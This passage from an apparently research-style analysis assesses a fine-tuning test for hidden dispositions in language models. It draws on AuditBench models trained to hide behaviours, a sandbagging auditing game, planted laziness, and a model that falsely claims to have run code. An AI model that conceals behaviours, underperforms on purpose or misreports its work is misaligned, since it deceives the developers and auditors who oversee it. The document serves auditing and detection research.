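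The controls had been trained to behave well under every system prompt, including those that promised no review, so they may have resisted the fine-tune more than an ordinary clean model would. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing the original Qwen3-14B with seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to hide behaviours. The fine-tune separated all seven from the original, most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of an adapter's parameters. However, the original had no extra training, so some of the difference might come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the hidden behaviours. The two experiments have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that they gave the same result.

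Kane and colleagues chose the seven models from an initial 13, keeping those that clearly showed their behaviour when prompted in the right way. The fine-tune might do worse on weaker tendencies, which are the ones a developer is most likely to miss by other means.

The training examples in this experiment were related to the hidden behaviour but were not examples of it. For a model that was sceptical of specific AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment of AI systems. Using related examples helps a developer who can only guess at the hidden behaviour, but it makes a positive result less specific. A model that quickly learns to sabotage work might already have had a tendency to sabotage, or only a related tendency, such as cutting corners.

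The choice of clean models matters as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team trying to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming classified two correctly when it could train the models and one when it couldn't. Harmless but unusual behaviours caused false positives with several detection methods. A success rate measured only on ordinary clean models would therefore be too low for a suspect model that might be harmless but unusual.

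A developer with a single suspect model may still have earlier checkpoints to compare it with. Gröger and colleagues' work on Pythia-12B shows that this comparison can be informative about capacities. After 2.1 billion tokens of pretraining, neither two worked examples in the prompt nor constant vectors could get the model to answer in any of 40 non-Latin writing systems, but rank-8 LoRA adapters succeeded with 39 or 40 of them. From 170 billion tokens onwards, constant vectors also succeeded with 32 to 39.

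If the early checkpoint is treated as lacking the capacity, an adapter's success is almost no evidence that a model already had it, but a constant vector's success is strong evidence. The size of the intervention matters because it changes the success rate on models that lack the capacity. A constant vector's success may not be better evidence about dispositions, since constant vectors can give a model many dispositions whether or not it was inclined to them. An early checkpoint is also a worse model in every respect, so a fine-tune might fail on it for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being tested.

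### Other behaviours as a control

A developer who has no clean model for comparison can fine-tune the suspect model on an arbitrary behaviour instead. That behaviour must be about as complex as the suspected one, and there should be no reason to think the model was already inclined to it. If the fine-tune installs it as easily as the suspected behaviour, then success in installing the suspected behaviour is not evidence of a prior tendency.

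Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of a difficult conversation. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it to express distress, to answer English questions in Greek, and to mention birds in almost every sentence. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters produced about as much distress as training all of them, while the other two behaviours needed at least 25%.

The targets may not have been equally difficult. Answering in Greek changes every word, whereas the distressed answers still dealt with the user's question. The references to birds are a closer match to the distress, since both can be added to an otherwise normal answer.

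The researchers also used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for which a large automated search had found prompts that make it claim to have run code when it has not. The same search had found no prompts that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. To compare the three behaviours, Kane and colleagues divided the score after partial training by the score after full training:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})},$$

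where $e$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after $t$ steps and $p$ is the fraction of parameters they trained. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. This agrees with the search. But developers train models specifically not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and that training could slow the fine-tune down whatever the model's tendencies. False claims about running code may also be easy for any model to learn. A clean model trained on the same three sets of examples would help to rule out both explanations.

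Some behaviours are hard to learn even for a model that already has them. One of the behaviours planted in Qwen3-8B was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list. When Kane and colleagues compared the five models without their controls, none learned laziness easily through fine-tuning 5% of the parameters, even the one in which it had been planted. A developer who relied on this comparison would have missed the hidden tendency, but comparing the model with a clean control did reveal a difference.

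A developer using the method also has to decide how much misbehaviour after how much training counts as a positive result, whereas the researchers in all of these experiments knew which model or behaviour was supposed to stand out. The right threshold seems to vary with the set-up. Gemma needed 5% of the parameters to show its full distress in one analysis, and 15% to 25% in another that compared it with two clean models. Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the method's false positive and false negative rates, which a developer would need to calculate the likelihood ratio.
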